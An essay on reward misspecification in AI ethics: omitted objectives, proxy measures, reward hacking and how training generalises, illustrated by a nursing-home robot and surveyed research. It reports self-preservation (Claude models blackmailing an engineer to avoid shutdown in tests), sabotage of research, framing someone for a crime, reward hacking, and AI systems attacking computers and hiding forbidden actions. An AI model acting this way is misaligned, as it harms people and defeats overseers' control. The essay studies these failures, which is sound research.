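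*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how far a system optimises a faulty objective. Stopping the robot at the third row would be ideal, but a designer who knew to stop it there would already know how much company is worth.

The loss in the nursing home is limited because residents can't get less than no company, but other omissions can lead to unlimited losses. Suppose the robot also manages the home's budget and can borrow money for cleaning. Spending $x$ thousand euros on cleaning is worth $10\sqrt{x}$, and each thousand euros of debt does 1 unit of harm, but the reward leaves out debt. Borrowing 25 thousand euros has a net value of 25, borrowing 100 thousand has a net value of 0, and borrowing 400 thousand has a net value of −200. The robot keeps borrowing because each further loan makes the home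 a little cleaner, which raises the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when losses of this kind can exceed any given amount. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and if something missing from the reward can get bad enough. Diminishing returns help produce these conditions because the robot gives up increasing amounts of what the reward omits for ever smaller gains in what it includes.

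The result assumes that more of each listed good always earns more reward. A designer could instead stop rewarding cleaning once the floors are clean. The robot would then have spare hours, which is an improvement, but no reason to spend them with the residents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to have the robot leave everything outside its reward unchanged, so that any increase in reward is a real gain. They admit this is hard when nobody has a list of what to leave unchanged. The other is for a person to revise the reward regularly. This helps only if the robot doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of an unlisted good for a tiny gain in a listed one, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

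The two remedies work best together. Suppose the robot has reached the last row of the table. The designer now fixes meals at five hours and rewards company and cleaning. The robot splits the other five hours evenly between them, and the value rises from 4.47 to 5.40. She then fixes company and rewards cleaning and meals, which raises the value to 5.45. If she keeps pairing the task that would gain most from another hour with the one that would gain least, the value approaches 5.48, although the reward never includes more than two tasks at once. But she has to notice that the residents are lonely and judge how much another hour would help. If nobody has thought of a consideration, the designer won't add it to the reward until somebody sees the damage.

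### Stand-in measures

Company is hard to measure, so the designer may reward minutes spent in residents' rooms. The robot can earn this reward by parking beside people who are asleep. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. In another, a robot placed itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The same kind of error is possible in the survival game in which "proportional force" depended only on distance.

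Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ its expected return under the stand-in. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ is then an improvement under the stand-in but a loss under the true reward. A stand-in is safe by this definition only if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, though it may rank them as equal.

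In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is a safe stand-in as long as the robot, for each room, either always cleans it or never does. A reward for the attic alone is not safe, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Ignoring differences between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rough rule, Skalse and colleagues suggest a designer can omit details if together they matter less than any detail she keeps.

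This rule fails once the robot can vary its behaviour at random. Suppose each room is worth 1 and the robot is given the safe reward for the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten earns an average reward of 1.1, and its work is worth 1.1. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen every day earns a reward of only 1, although its work is worth 2.

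Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither reward is constant and the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a stand-in is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof is simplest for an agent that can pick one of two policies at random and stick to it. Suppose a stand-in is safe. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Any other policy $\pi$ is exactly as good as some mixture of these two under the true reward, and as some mixture of them under the stand-in. If the two mixtures were different, one halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, so the stand-in wouldn't be safe. The mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards give the same ranking.

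The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum under the stand-in, or only those that are nearly deterministic. If the agent has a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, some safe stand-in with a different ranking always exists, but there may be few to choose from. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a simplified reward can rank two of the four deterministic policies equally, but only certain pairs.

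Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy washes few dishes but solves climate change, although no robot will come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work could ignore small errors, or consider how likely a learner is to encounter each pair of policies.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It starts from a reference policy under which the stand-in and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the best policy under the stand-in earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans each of the three rooms on half of all days, so its work is worth 1.5 on average. The best policy under the reward for the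 attic and bedroom cleans at least those two rooms, so its work is worth at least 2. The reward therefore isn't hackable by this definition. The definition seems closer to what a designer needs to know, but it applies only to the best policy, which a learner may never reach.

In practice, reward hacking is common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and others built faulty rewards for nine settings in 2022, and that agents hacked the reward in five of them. Sometimes the true reward rose with the faulty reward at first, then suddenly collapsed. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before deployment.

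Raising the ethical weight does not fix an ethical reward that measures the wrong thing. If the reward counts minutes spent in residents' rooms, a larger weight gives the robot more incentive to leave the cleaning and sit beside sleeping residents.

### Situations nobody foresaw

A better measure of company might be minutes of conversation with a resident who is awake. On most days, more conversation does most residents good, as the designer's tests confirm. Then the robot visits the woman whose husband has just died. The reward includes company, and the robot correctly measures how long they talk, but talking no longer benefits her.

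The designer could treat this as another omission and add an exception for people in mourning. She would then need exceptions for residents who have a headache, are on the telephone or are tired of the robot. A person who understood why company matters could handle most of these cases without a list, but a learner cannot work out the exceptions from a reward based on minutes of conversation.

### What extra objectives can cure

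Adding an objective directly fixes an omission, provided that somebody notices the omission and can measure what is missing. If the reward includes an accurate measure of company, the value in the nursing home returns to 5.48.

If the measure is bad, however, adding the objective can be worse than leaving it out. Suppose the robot spends all three hours and twenty minutes of its company time beside sleeping residents. Only cleaning and meals then benefit anyone, and the total value is $2\sqrt{10/3} \approx 3.65$. That is less than the 4.47 the residents got when the reward left out company, because the robot now spends less time on cleaning and meals.

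Using several stand-ins for the same thing can help if they fail in different circumstances. The designer could measure both minutes in the room and minutes of conversation. If she adds them, the robot still earns something by parking beside a bed at night. If she rewards only the lower of the two totals, it earns nothing that way. Any weighted sum of stand-ins is itself a single reward, so by Skalse and colleagues' theorem it either reproduces the true ranking exactly or puts some policies in the wrong order. Separate objectives are useful here mainly because they allow other ways to combine the measures, but even rewarding the lower total fails if a robot can increase both by keeping a tired resident awake.

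Extra objectives help least with unforeseen situations, because someone has to foresee a situation to write an objective for it. The agent could instead learn something more general from its training cases and apply it to new ones.

### Evidence from language models

Developers train large language models on a limited range of situations, and people then use the models in many others. Experiments on these models therefore give some evidence about whether training carries over to situations nobody foresaw.

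In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied why the company's earlier Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in tests built around fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trace most of the problem to a gap in safety training, which had used almost only ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model could act by itself, for example by sending emails.

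They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the tests, using examples in which the AI behaved well. They then added examples in which it also discussed its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a different kind of example, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

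| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second and third rows, the AI refuses to do wrong. Those in the third row differ mainly in discussing why more often, which suggests that the reasons helped. The advice examples used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas and achieved about the same result.

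The more important difference appeared in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations than these tests. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, but the model trained on advice did better in them. A developer who trained only on cases like the test would therefore get a good score but could no longer use the test to detect the wider problem. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such cases. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

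Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

In one failed attempt, the researchers selected training examples with a preference model, a reward function learned from comparisons that Anthropic used to train Claude. This worked even less well than selecting the examples in which the AI behaved well. They think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of what is appropriate in this kind of dilemma. If so, the model is an example of a reward that works in familiar situations but fails in new ones.

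The advice examples also relied on a written objective. Another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The people who wrote the constitution can forget a consideration as easily as the designer of a reward can. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. They think developers still need to find a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

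OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers started with three copies of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

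On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third model. On tests in which the models acted as agents, all three averaged about the same. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on stories of good behaviour.

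These documents also explained why the AI chose as it did, so including reasons is not always enough. But the two companies used different models, documents and later training. Their results agree in one case, OpenAI's blackmail test, where the model trained on good behaviour did better than the one trained on bad behaviour.

Seven months after the study of advice, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Training on principles may generalise better than training on cases, but evidently it still doesn't generalise well enough.

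Developers are nevertheless relying more on models' judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on the view that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised document keeps firm limits on what the models may do. Relying on judgement is a reasonable response to situations nobody foresaw, but it works only if the model's judgement is good in those situations, and the experiments leave that in doubt.

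None of these experiments compares a list of explicit rewards with a single reward. Most trained models on examples or documents, though Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. The results count against any method that specifies good behaviour only through cases its designers thought of, whether it uses one reward or several. To test whether separate rewards help, researchers could train one model on separate rewards for, say, honesty and avoiding harm, and another on a single overall reward for the same examples. They would then have to test both models in situations unlike those in training.

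### How researchers define the values they encode

A designer is more likely to notice a missing consideration or a poor measure if she has stated what the reward is meant to represent. Two reviews suggest that researchers often skip this step.

Vishwanath and colleagues' review of reinforcement learning and machine ethics began with 605 search results and kept either 62 or 48 papers (the review gives both numbers). It sorted them by ethical theory, with 12 under duty-based ethics, 4 under virtue ethics, 13 under values supplied by human experts and 11 under consequentialism. The consequentialism count means little, because the reviewers put a paper there if it didn't mention rules or norms.

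Vishwanath and colleagues also found that few research teams used the same test environments, and that most compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics. Such a comparison can show that adding an ethical reward changes behaviour, but not that this reward represents a value better than another would. They think researchers should now treat it as established that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behaviour, and they ask for work on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints. They also warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around the developers' moral feelings. Such methods are especially prone to omissions, because developers' feelings are a poor guide to what they have overlooked.

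In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues examined research on aligning AI systems, mostly language models, with human values. They started from four highly cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines "value", whether it treats values as measurable and whose values it concerns.

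They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Most (82 per cent) used people's preferences as a proxy for their values, while 9 per cent based values on principles. About 87 per cent used utility maximisation, and 91 per cent didn't say whose values they meant.

Some of these figures are unsurprising because the sample's four starting papers are mainly about training AI systems on human feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. The figures describe this branch of research, which overlaps little with the work on explicit ethical rewards.

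Some of the answers are also unreliable. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between annotators of about 85 per cent, but the figures for individual questions average about 70. Annotators agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 86 per cent on whether it relies on preferences. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53 per cent of papers treat them as fixed is weak evidence. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of papers would agree about 67 per cent of the time, so even the headline figure is less reliable than it looks.

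The finding about preferences is better supported, and it concerns a proxy used across much of the field. Someone may prefer an answer because it is shorter or more flattering, and a reward learned from her choices will favour those features. Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards replacing human judges with language models, partly to save money and time. The model's choice is then a proxy for a person's preference, which is itself a proxy for what she values.
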